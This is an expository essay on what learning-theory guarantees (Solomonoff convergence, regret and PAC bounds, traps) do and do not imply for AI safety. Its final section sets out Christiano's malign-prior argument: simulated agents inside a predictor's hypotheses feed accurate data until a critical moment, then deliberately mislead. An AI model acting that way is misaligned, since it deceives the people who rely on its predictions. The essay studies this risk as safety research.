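# What learning theory guarantees about an AI's world model, and what it leaves open about safety

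## What a guarantee about a learned world model says

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a system can learn from data, and how fast. A typical theorem fixes a learning rule and a set of possible data sources, then bounds some measure of the learner's error for every source in the set. Some theorems concern learners that only watch and predict, while others concern agents, whose actions change what they see next. Ray Solomonoff posed a very general prediction problem in 1964. Marcus Hutter added actions to it in 2000 and proposed an ideal agent called AIXI as the solution. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treat both as first attempts to state what a machine that learns about an arbitrary world is supposed to do.

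The theorems matter for safety because an agent that plans acts on its beliefs about its surroundings, so proving it safe requires showing that those beliefs are good enough. Many results in learning theory seem suited to this, but whether they are depends on exactly what each theorem bounds and in which worlds the bound holds.

### The learner and its environment

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is called the history. In the textbook case, a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Leike drops that restriction, so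 they may depend on anything in the history.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. Its value at a given history is the reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The expectation E averages over everything the environment might produce and any randomness in the policy.

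The agent sees only its history, not the rule by which the environment works. From that history it can build a world model, which gives probabilities for what it will observe next, given the history and the action it is about to take. A world model needs these probabilities for every action open to the agent, but the agent gets data only about the action it takes. Predictions about the actions it takes are called on-policy, and predictions about the actions it doesn't take are called off-policy. (Leike makes the same distinction between learning algorithms that learn the value of the policy they follow and those that learn the value of another policy.) An agent can accurately predict the results of everything it does and still be badly wrong about what it never tries, and its history may not reveal the error.

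The cleanest way to build a world model is Bayesian. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible, and a prior, which gives each environment ν in the class a weight w(ν). After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

w(ν | h) = w(ν)·ν(h) / Σ w(ν′)·ν′(h)

The term ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in h, and the sum runs over the whole class. The world model averages all the environments' predictions using the posterior weights, so its predictions come to depend more on the environments that have predicted well.

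Solomonoff induction and AIXI both base their prior on simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million. The prior gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−K), so simpler environments get more weight, but every environment in the class gets a weight above zero.

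Bayes' rule only redistributes weight within the hypothesis class, so an environment that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight, however well it fits the data. Most of the theorems therefore assume realizability, which means that the true environment is in the class. Leike explicitly assumes that the data come from an unknown source in a known countable class. Realizability is easy to accept for a class as wide as "all computable environments", but much harder for any class that a real computer can search.

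### Two levers

A small example is enough to separate most of the ideas. An agent pulls one of two levers at every step, forever. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The right lever's reward depends on which of two worlds the agent is in. In world G, it gives 0.9 each time. In world B, the first pull of the right lever gives no reward, and neither lever gives any reward after that. The agent observes only its reward, and its hypothesis class contains exactly G and B, so realizability holds.

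With a discount factor of 0.99, pulling left forever has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 in either world. Pulling right forever has a value of 90 in G and 0 in B. The left lever gives the same reward in both worlds, so the agent can't learn which world it is in by pulling left, however many times it does so. It can find out only by pulling right, which may be fatal.

The right lever in world B leads to a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the value the agent can attain. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a survey of a research programme that looks for alignment proofs in learning theory, gives the everyday example of jumping off a cliff and a formal example with two environments. In both environments, each of two actions leads to a state that the agent can never leave. One state is better than the other, and which action leads to the better one depends on the environment.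 That agent has to gamble at once, whereas an agent with the two levers can put off the gamble as long as it likes by pulling the left one, though it gives up 0.4 a step if the world is G.

### Four things a theorem can limit

Prediction error is the distance between the world model's probabilities and the true ones, usually measured at the steps in the agent's actual history. This quantity comes closest to what people usually mean by having "a good model of the world".

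Lost value is the shortfall in reward against a stated benchmark. Learning theorists call its sum over time regret. The benchmark for regret is often the best policy for an agent that knows the true environment from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on that sum. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Many PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds limit the number of bad steps an agent takes. In Leike's statement, an algorithm has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is more than ε worse than optimal on at most C(ε, δ) steps. Each step is usually judged against the best the agent could still do from that point. The number δ bounds the chance that the count of bad steps exceeds the limit, not the chance that one of those steps is a disaster.

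When people ask whether a system is safe, most have in mind the probability of a catastrophe. To limit that probability, someone must first define which events count as catastrophes. In the example, it is the probability that the agent ever pulls the right lever in world B.

The table compares these for two simple Bayesian agents, one that always pulls left and one that pulls right from the first step.

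| Agent and world | Steps with a wrong prediction | Reward lost per step | Bad steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, in G | none | 0.4 | all | 0 |
| Always left, in B | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Right from the start, in G | at most one | 0 | none | 0 |
| Right from the start, in B | at most one | 0.5 | one | 1 |

The bottom row is the more worrying one. This agent is wrong about the world at most once, since from the second step on it knows that it is in world B and correctly predicts that its reward will be zero. It also makes only one bad move, because after that move every policy is worth the same. A theorem that limits prediction errors or bad steps could therefore easily hold for this agent. The agent in the top row has the opposite problem. It predicts perfectly and faces no danger, but it misses almost half the available reward forever.

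A limit on one quantity can sometimes imply a limit on another, given a further assumption. Leike derives low regret from a guarantee of eventual good behaviour by also assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, which world B does not. A limit on lost value can also limit the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in world B an agent pulls the right lever at the first step with probability q, and otherwise stays with the left lever for ever. It loses 50q of value on average, so if a theorem guaranteed an average loss below 1, the chance of ruin would be below 2 per cent. This inference works only because the ruin reduces the reward. If the right lever had kept paying 0.9 while injuring somebody in the next room, the agent would have lost no value by pulling it, and the theorem would not have limited the chance of injury.

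Trained networks have a similar gap, because training loss measures performance on only one distribution of inputs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a model can have low training loss but act unsafely in a different setting, such as after the inputs shift or when an adversary picks the worst possible prompt.

It also matters which worlds the limit holds for. Kosoy distinguishes Bayes-optimality, which means doing best on average over the agent's prior, from a frequentist guarantee, which requires the agent to do well in every environment in the class. If an agent's prior puts nearly all its weight on G, pulling the right lever immediately is provably best on average, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will do well in world B. Kosoy argues for frequentist guarantees because we only ever observe one universe, and it is not obvious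 why an agent that does well across an imagined ensemble should do especially well in ours.

### Proofs about a system's search

Someone who hopes to prove a capable AI safe needs such guarantees because inspecting its program is not enough to prove that it will behave well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why, using the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they could justifiably believe that its moves would tend to steer the board towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that, for a system that works across many unforeseen situations, one must verify what it is trying to do, because nobody can verify its behaviour in every context.

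Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been working towards such proofs for some years. He called the goal Friendly AI, roughly an AI that benefits people and does not destroy them. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), he defined it technically as an invariant that a self-improving system provably obeys. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he specified that the guarantee is "written over the AI's internal search criterion for actions ...".

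Yudkowsky made the statement closest to the point about beliefs in March 2010, in a signed comment on *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wrote that the proof would cover only events inside a computer's processor and would not prove a good physical outcome. It would show something like "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that the system keeps this property as it rewrites itself.

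Yudkowsky confined the proof to the processor because a chip is close to deterministic, and a valid proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, provided the axioms are sound. Testing lacks that property. His *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) sets the goal of keeping the total probability of catastrophic failure from building up with each self-modification. In the 2008 essay, he had written of a billion modifications in a row. If each carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of getting through them all would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

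Such a proof covers only how the agent acts given its beliefs. Suppose someone has correctly proved that an agent at the two levers always follows the policy with the highest expected value under its posterior. If the agent starts in world B with a prior that favours G, it pulls the right lever, as proved, and all reward ends. Its beliefs came from a prior and from data, and a proof about the code does not determine what data the agent will receive. Extending the proof from the agent's search to the outcome requires the further premise that its beliefs are accurate where its choices depend on them. If the agent learns its beliefs, that premise has to come from learning theory.

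Yudkowsky's comment does not draw this last inference or mention learning theory. Goertzel came close to it in the revised post. He distinguished an internally Friendly AI from a physically Friendly one, and the link between the two worried him more than the internal proof did, because all science extrapolates from a finite set of observations. His extreme example is a race of aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. If they existed, switching on an AI that intelligent would doom its planet, even if its internal proof were perfect. In reinforcement learning terms, the aliens are a trap, and earlier observations might not reveal it. Kosoy makes the connection to learning theory explicitly, arguing that if a safety scheme relies on an AI learning human values, someone has to show that the AI will get enough information to learn them in a practical amount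 of time.

These limits don't make the proofs worthless. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013) gives a useful comparison from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still correct, but it didn't cover that attacker. Kosoy similarly argues that alignment proofs reduce the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions of the model. That is better than relying on a chain of hunches, but the assumptions still need checking. For a learned world model, they include realizability and, very often, the absence of traps.

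Another proposal relies less on learning. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes combining mathematical proofs with scientific world models that people can audit. It holds that it will eventually be possible to build such models to cover the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. A proof about a learning agent relies on a convergence theorem, and a proof using one of these models would rely on the audit instead. The proof would still need a premise about the world, so an auditor who knew only what the left lever does would have to establish what the right lever does without pulling it.

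## Proofs about passive prediction: Solomonoff induction

A passive learner sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and, before each symbol, gives probabilities for what will come next. Its predictions don't affect the sequence, so it can't trap itself through a bad action or be wrong about actions it hasn't tried. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the probabilities of one such learner converge to the true ones in any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This is one of the strongest results about learned beliefs. The proof takes only a few lines and gives an explicit limit on the learner's total error.

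### The universal mixture

Suppose the sequence comes from an unknown source μ, which gives each possible next symbol a probability that may depend on everything before it. For example, the sequence could be a weather record, with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. The theorem assumes only that μ is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. According to Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, all physical theories are computable in this sense.

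Solomonoff's learner applies Bayes' rule to a hypothesis class that contains every computable source. Its beliefs before it has seen any data form the universal mixture M:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x)

Here x is a finite string of symbols, ν(x) is the probability that the source ν produces a sequence beginning with x, and the sum is over all sources in the class. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next symbol is a with probability M(xa)/M(x). This equals the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by each source's posterior probability.

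The class also contains some sources whose probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. They are included because no program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, but a program can list a wider set, the enumerable semimeasures, which allows such sources. The shortfall comes from programs that print a few symbols and then stop, or run forever without printing another. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* rescales M's predictions so that they add up to one. The convergence theorem holds with or without this rescaling.

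Another definition of M makes it easier to see why it favours simple sources. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, produces output beginning with x when it is fed coin tosses in place of a program. A particular 20-bit program turns up about once in a million tries, and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe the two definitions as equivalent up to multiplicative constants. Switching between them changes the error limits below by a fixed number of bits.

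### The convergence theorem

M is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to the true source. Dropping all the others gives

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance. M may give the actual data a lower probability than μ does, but never lower by more than a factor of 2^K(μ), however long the data become. Taking logarithms turns the factor into a sum:

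ln [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the left-hand side splits into one part for each step. Averaging over the strings that μ produces turns the part for step t into the average of a standard measure of the distance between two predictions, relative entropy:

dₜ = Σ μ(a | past)·ln [μ(a | past)/M(a | past)]

The sum runs over the possible next symbols a. Relative entropy is zero when the two predictions agree and positive when they differ. Writing E for the average under μ, we get

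E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the limit also holds for the infinite sum.

It remains to turn relative entropy into ordinary error. With two symbols, let p be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and let m be the learner's probability for it. A standard inequality gives 2(m − p)² ≤ dₜ at every step, and therefore

E[Σ (m − p)²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

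Hutter uses this one-symbol form of the theorem. Chernov and colleagues add up the squared errors on all the symbols, so their bound is twice as large, K(μ) ln 2. For two symbols the forms agree, because an error of 0.2 in the probability of rain is also an error of 0.2 in the probability of no rain, and the sum used by Chernov and colleagues counts both. Since the total is finite, the learner's error tends to zero with probability 1.

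Suppose that K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-byte program. The one-symbol limit on the total squared error is then 500 × 0.693, or about 347. Each step on which the learner's probability is wrong by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to that total, so the expected number of such steps over an infinite sequence is at most about 1,386. For errors of 0.1 or more, the limit is about 34,700 steps. The theorem does not restrict when those steps occur.

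A limit on the average number of bad steps still allows a 10 per cent chance of reaching ten times that limit. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a much stronger limit on that chance. It measures error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. For a source of 1,000 bits, the expected number of steps on which this distance reaches a threshold ε is at most 693/ε. The chance of reaching (693 + c)/ε such steps is at most e^(−c/2). With c = 20, the chance of exceeding the limit by 3 per cent or more is below 1 in 20,000.

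### From probabilities to mistakes

People often want a definite guess instead of a probability. The simplest case is a deterministic source, which produces one fixed sequence, such as the binary digits of π. At each step, M gives some probability to the wrong symbol. Chernov and colleagues show that these probabilities add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 693 if K(μ) is 1,000 bits. The same bound applies to the learner's expected number of mistakes if it draws each guess at random using M's probabilities.

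Leike gives a short argument that limits the actual number of mistakes, not just the average, for a learner that always guesses the most likely symbol. Whenever this learner guesses wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so M's probability for the whole sequence so far drops by at least half. That probability starts at 1 or less, and by dominance it can never fall below 2^(−K(μ)). It can therefore halve at most K(μ) times, so the learner makes at most K(μ) mistakes, or 1,000 in the example. Chernov and colleagues argue that no learner can be expected to do much better with two symbols, because each observation provides at most one bit of information about the source.

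If the source is random, even a predictor that knows μ goes on making mistakes forever. The natural comparison is then with this informed predictor. Solomonoff's own theorem does not settle how the comparison comes out. As Hutter points out, it would allow the informed predictor's error rate to fall like 1/n² while the learner's fell like 1/n. In that case the informed predictor would make finitely many mistakes on average and the learner infinitely many. Hutter closed the gap with a separate bound for predictors that guess at random using their stated probabilities:

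learner's mistakes − informed predictor's mistakes ≤ H + √(2·H·informed predictor's mistakes)

The mistake counts are expected totals up to any chosen step, and H is again at most K(μ) ln 2, apart from a constant. So if the informed predictor makes finitely many mistakes, the learner does too.

Suppose a source of 1,000 bits always gives one of the two symbols a probability of 0.9, and which symbol it favours depends on the past in some complicated way. An informed predictor that guesses at random using these probabilities is wrong on 18 per cent of steps. After a million steps it has made about 180,000 mistakes, and the learner has made at most about 16,500 more. After a billion steps the learner may have made up to about 500,000 more, but that is only one extra mistake in every 2,000 steps.

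Guessing at random is a poor strategy here, since always choosing the favoured symbol would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Leike proves a much better bound for predictors that choose the likeliest symbol. If the true probabilities are always at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most K(μ) ln 2/ε. In the example ε is 0.4, so the learner makes at most about 1,733 extra mistakes on average, however long the sequence runs. The bound holds because the learner guesses differently from the informed predictor only when its own probability is on the wrong side of one half, and each such step uses up a sizeable part of the fixed total of relative entropy.

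These bounds extend to decisions. Suppose a forecaster chooses each day whether to carry an umbrella, and every combination of choice and weather has a loss between 0 and 1. Chernov and colleagues take the difference between the expected losses of deciding with M and deciding with μ each day, and show that half its square, summed over all days, is at most K(μ) ln 2 in expectation. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected number of days on which the difference is 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 139,000. The argument requires that decisions don't affect later data, which holds here because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. It gives no such limit for an agent whose choices affect what it sees next.

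### Beliefs about the whole future

The theorems so far cover only predictions of the next symbol. A planner usually needs longer-range predictions, such as whether a bridge will stand for fifty years. Small errors at each step could add up to a large error about a distant event.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this does not happen for a wide class of learners. In Leike's account of their theorem, the condition is absolute continuity, which means that any event the learner gives probability zero must also have true probability zero. Under this condition, the largest difference between the learner's probability and the true probability, over all events about the sequence, tends to zero with probability 1 as data come in. This is called merging of beliefs. Dominance implies absolute continuity, so M merges with every computable source.

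The reason is that when μ generates the data, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) converges with probability 1 as the string x grows, and dominance keeps the limit above zero. Once the ratio is close to its limit, M and μ must give nearly the same probability to whatever long continuation the source produces, because otherwise the ratio would move again.

Leike applies the theorem to a standard puzzle about induction. An observer records whether each object it meets is a raven and whether it is black. Because it can see only finitely many ravens, it is unclear how it could ever become confident that all ravens are black. If the true source never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1. Merging therefore covers claims about infinitely many observations, although the theorem does not bound how long the learner needs to become confident in them.

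Making few mistakes does not by itself guarantee that a learner has accurate probabilities. In Leike's example, a coin lands heads a third of the time, but a learner is permanently convinced that the probability is a quarter. The learner guesses tails on every toss, as would a predictor that knew the true probability, so both make exactly the same mistakes. But the learner's estimate of how many heads to expect in a thousand tosses is wrong and never improves. A low mistake count is therefore weak evidence of a good world model unless someone has checked the probabilities behind the guesses.

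### After some data have come in

Solomonoff's limit covers the whole sequence from the first symbol, including errors that no longer matter to anyone who starts relying on the learner today. Chernov and colleagues derived limits on the errors still to come, given the data so far. Their simplest one replaces K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it receives the data x as input. After l observations, the expected total of future squared errors is at most

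(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2,

apart from a constant. The more the data reveal about the source, the smaller K(μ|x) becomes.

The improvement can be very large. Chernov and colleagues imagine a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, at 512 by 512 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours for each pixel. If the picture has no pattern, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows a total error of more than 4 million. Yet any sensible observer would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times. Under the new bound, the limit on all future error drops to a constant once the learner has seen the first picture, because a very short program can then recover the source from the data.

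The original limit of K(μ) ln 2 does not automatically hold for the future after every possible run of data. Suppose that the source is a fair coin and that the first thousand tosses all happen to be heads. M then gives another head a probability close to 1, while the true probability is still one half. The expected total stays small only because such a run is so unlikely. Chernov and colleagues measure how unusual the data are by the randomness deficiency,

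d(x) = log₂ [M(x)/μ(x)],

which is close to 1,000 after the thousand heads and small for typical data. Their sharper bound on future error contains K(d), the complexity of this number, instead of the number itself. Describing the number 1,000 takes roughly 20 bits at most, plus a constant. So M can be badly wrong straight after a freak run, but it needs only a few more tosses to recover.

The term K(l) can grow slowly with the length of the data, to about 40 bits after a million observations, which means the limit on future error could rise as the learner sees more. In their sharper bound, Chernov and colleagues replace the conditional complexity with a version that can only fall as data arrive, so for typical data the limit does not grow with time.

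### An exception for individual sequences

All the convergence results above hold "with probability 1", so they can fail on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. Mathematicians hoped to identify exactly which sequences guarantee convergence. The natural candidates were the Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every statistical test that a program can carry out. For a fair coin, one such test is whether the proportion of heads tends to one half. The set of Martin-Löf random sequences has probability 1. A sequence belongs to it if, over all initial segments x of the sequence, M(x) never exceeds μ(x) by more than a constant factor.

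Two published works contained an incorrect proof that M converges on every random sequence. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the proof cannot be repaired, because convergence can fail. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal M and a random sequence of fair coin tosses on which M's predictions do not converge to one half. Their result left open whether a different choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter later proved, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, that no universal mixture converges on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that does, but it does not dominate the whole class.

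The exception matters little in practice, because a fair coin produces the exceptional sequence with probability zero and every bound on expected errors still holds. But it means that a particular record of data can pass all the statistical tests for a source without M's predictions on it converging to that source's probabilities.

### Same predictions, different mechanisms

It would be easy to read the convergence theorem as a proof that the learner finds out how the world works. The theorem proves only that the learner ends up with the right probabilities for its observations. Bayes' rule shows why there is a difference. After data x, the posterior weights of two sources ν₁ and ν₂ stand in the ratio

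[w(ν₁)/w(ν₂)] × [ν₁(x)/ν₂(x)].

If the two sources give the same probability to everything that actually happens, the second factor is always 1. The ratio of their posterior probabilities then stays equal to the prior ratio, however much data the learner sees.

Two programs can print the same positions of the planets in the night sky using different models. One puts the sun at the centre, and the other puts the Earth at the centre and adds whatever corrections it needs to match. If the Earth-centred program is ten bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the sun-centred one, and that ratio is the same after a thousand years of observations. The difference in weight comes entirely from the learner's prior. If the Earth-centred program were the true mechanism, the learner would still give more weight to the sun-centred one while predicting perfectly.

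A mixture also doesn't have to contain any single model that explains its predictions. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where the learner gives these hypotheses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. Under the more probable hypothesis, the chance of heads is 1/3. The best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9, which matches neither hypothesis.

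The minimum description length method instead commits to a single hypothesis, choosing the one that minimizes the combined length of its own description and the description of the data. Leike reports that this method's beliefs also merge with the truth whenever the true source is in the class. Yet the chosen hypothesis can change infinitely often, so the method's predictions can converge even if it never settles on one explanation. For deterministic sources, Chernov and colleagues note that its error bounds are exponentially worse than the full mixture's, because a wrong prediction by the mixture rules out half the weight, while a wrong prediction by a single chosen hypothesis may rule out only that hypothesis.

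Defenders of Solomonoff induction accept all this but deny that it is a weakness. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that only predictions matter in practice, since models are useful only for the decisions they support. This seems right for a learner that only watches. If two programs make the same predictions about every observation it will ever receive, choosing the wrong one does no harm. The argument is weaker when the data cover only some of the situations in which people will use the model. Someone who watches another person pull only the left lever can predict every observation perfectly and still have no evidence about whether the right lever is safe.

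### The choice of machine

Since data never separate programs with equal predictions, simplicity has to decide between them, and simplicity depends on the machine that runs the programs. A concept that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length in bits of an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so for every object x

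K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same argument works in the other direction with a second interpreter. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed amount to the bound on total error and does not affect long-run convergence.

The length of an interpreter can matter a great deal at finite times. A 4-kilobyte interpreter, though small by ordinary standards, is about 33,000 bits long. Adding it to a 1,000-bit source raises the limit on the number of steps with an error of 0.5 or more from 1,386 to about 47,000.

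A deliberately bad machine can do far worse. Suppose that V checks whether its input begins with a particular million-bit password. If it does, V runs the rest of the input as a program on U. Otherwise, V copies its input to its output. V is still universal, because it can run any program for U that follows the password. But when V receives coin tosses as input, it almost always prints them unchanged, so a learner that uses V starts out practically certain that it is watching a fair coin. If this learner sees only zeros, it will give the next zero a probability close to one half for about a million steps, then quickly switch to the right answer. The convergence theorem still holds, because every ordinary source is about a million bits more complex relative to V.

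Leike concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the limit even with a terrible universal Turing machine, but that no guarantee for a finite time can be independent of the machine. Any claim about the learner's accuracy after a finite time therefore assumes a sensible choice of machine. This choice matters more for AIXI, whose actions depend on the same prior.

The limit is also hard to determine in a particular case. No program can compute K for every object, so there is no general method for finding the smallest valid limit. The length of any program that computes μ gives a valid limit, but someone who has such a program already knows the source and has little need of the learner. M is incomputable as well, so any real system can only approximate it. One computable alternative is the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. Leike reports a guarantee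 for it that covers sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. For deterministic sources of this kind, the limit on expected mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas for M it stays constant.

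## Where the errors may fall, and what happens if the true world is not in the class

Solomonoff's theorem limits only a learner's total error, so the errors can fall on any steps, including the few that matter most. It also assumes realizability, so it doesn't apply when the true source is missing from the hypothesis class.

### Spending the error budget

Suppose a predictor warns the operators of a power station about faults, and its data come from a deterministic source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The probabilities it gives to wrong symbols add up to at most 693. If the station has one real emergency a year for fifty years, the predictor can miss all fifty and still be far below that limit.

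Counting losses instead of errors doesn't help much. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lets every decision have a loss between 0 and 1. He compares the learner's expected total loss, L, with the loss L* of a decision-maker who knows the source:

(√L − √L*)² ≤ 2·K(μ) ln 2

Suppose a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and the informed decision-maker never loses anything. For a source 1,000 bits long, the upper limit on L is then 1,386 catastrophes. The limit falls below one catastrophe only if the source is less than one bit long.

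These are upper limits, and a learner may do much better. Many of its errors will come early, when it has seen little data. But some wrong hypotheses match the data perfectly for a very long time, and the learner can't discard them until the data contradict them.

### The next step and all later steps

Hutter describes the bounds on total error as strong and the bounds on the error at a single step as weak. A sequence of zeros shows why. For every n, there is a program that prints n − 1 zeros and then a one. The program has to specify n, so its weight is about 2^(−K(n)), ignoring constant factors. After n − 1 zeros, the universal mixture M therefore gives a one at step n a probability of about 2^(−K(n)).

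At most steps, M's probability of a one is tiny. A typical step number near 10^100 has no description much shorter than its 333 binary digits, so M's probability of a one at that step is around 10^(−100) or less. But 10^100 itself has a very short description. If that description takes 40 bits, M's probability of a one at step 10^100 is about one in a trillion.

The probability M assigns to a one ever appearing falls far more slowly. After n zeros, it is at least about 2^(−m(n)), where m(n) is the smallest complexity of any number greater than n. A tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below, is a huge number but has a short description. If that description takes 60 bits, the probability stays above about 10^(−18) until the learner has seen that many zeros.

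m(n) grows more slowly than any computable function that rises to infinity. To prove this, let f be any such function with whole-number values that never decrease. Given n, let N be the first number at which f exceeds f(n). N is larger than n, and a program can find it from f(n) alone. So m(n) is at most the complexity of f(n) plus a constant. This bound is roughly 2·log₂ f(n) or less, which is smaller than f(n) once f(n) is large.

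A long record of success is therefore much stronger evidence that a system will succeed tomorrow than that it will never fail. Someone who wants to permanently stop monitoring the system needs evidence that it will never fail.

### Christiano's argument

A program that prints zeros and then a one errs at a harmful moment only by chance. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may give substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents that have a reason to choose such a moment. The core of the argument, as given in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), is that many of the programs will contain agents with preferences, and those agents have an incentive to alter the predictions.

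Suppose a learner uses the universal prior to predict the output of a camera, and people make important decisions based on its predictions. The intended hypothesis simulates the laws of physics and reads off the data at the camera's location. Specifying both the laws and the location adds bits to its length. A rival hypothesis simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which a civilization evolves. Its inhabitants work out that their universe is a short program, so anyone who uses the universal prior will give it some weight. To influence those people, they find places in their universe that a simple output rule might read and write there the data that a camera in an important world would record, until a critical moment when they write something false.

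The rival hypothesis does not have to specify the civilization's technology or plans, because they develop from its laws and starting conditions. It may also need few bits to specify its target, because the civilization can build something conspicuous and imitate only data streams that affect major decisions, whereas the camera is in an arbitrary place. In the discussion below Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano adds that the civilization needn't be fully committed. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of attempting the scheme, the hypothesis loses about seven bits.

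The convergence theorem does not rule out a confident error at a critical step. Suppose a rival hypothesis is ten bits simpler than the true one and makes the same predictions until that step. It then has about 1,000 times the weight of the true hypothesis, so M gives the false symbol a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The rival loses nearly all its weight at the next update, and the error uses up about ten bits of the theorem's bound on total error. A bound of 1,000 bits leaves room for about a hundred such errors.

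Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) disputed this point. One argued that the error bound rules out hypotheses with goals of their own, and another replied that such a hypothesis can predict very well on average and choose when to fail. The arithmetic supports the second commenter, but it doesn't settle whether a simple enough hypothesis of this kind exists.

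### Replies to the argument

Cohen mainly objects that the inhabitants can't know how their universe produces output. In his formal version, a Turing machine simulates their world on work tapes and writes predictions on a separate output tape that has no effect on the inhabitants. For every machine that writes a one in a given state, an equally likely machine writes a zero. He concludes that no amount of intelligence would let them control their message, so trying would be irrational.

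Christiano replies that this uncertainty lowers the weight of the intended hypothesis just as much. Most output rules don't read the camera either, and a rule that swaps ones and zeros halves the weight of both. The inhabitants can also write to many possible channels at once. This seems to answer the symmetry objection, but it requires them to spend resources on a plan whose success they will never observe.

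Cohen and Hutter offer a simpler objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. On Christiano's account, the civilization picks a data stream from some distribution over important, exploitable worlds. They argue that a program could sample from that distribution directly, without simulating a civilization first, and that this program would be much simpler and contain no agents who would later turn on the learner. They also point out that the civilization still has to hit on the camera's exact location, though its advantage was supposed to come from not having to do so.

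The objection succeeds only if a direct definition of "important and exploitable" is shorter than the laws of a universe that happens to produce agents who care about such worlds. Nobody has calculated either length. In his exchange with Christiano, Cohen tentatively put two of the competing search rules within 8 to 15 bits of each other, which is a factor of 256 to about 33,000 in weight. Changing the universal machine can easily shift complexities by much more than that, so whether the objection succeeds may well depend on the machine.

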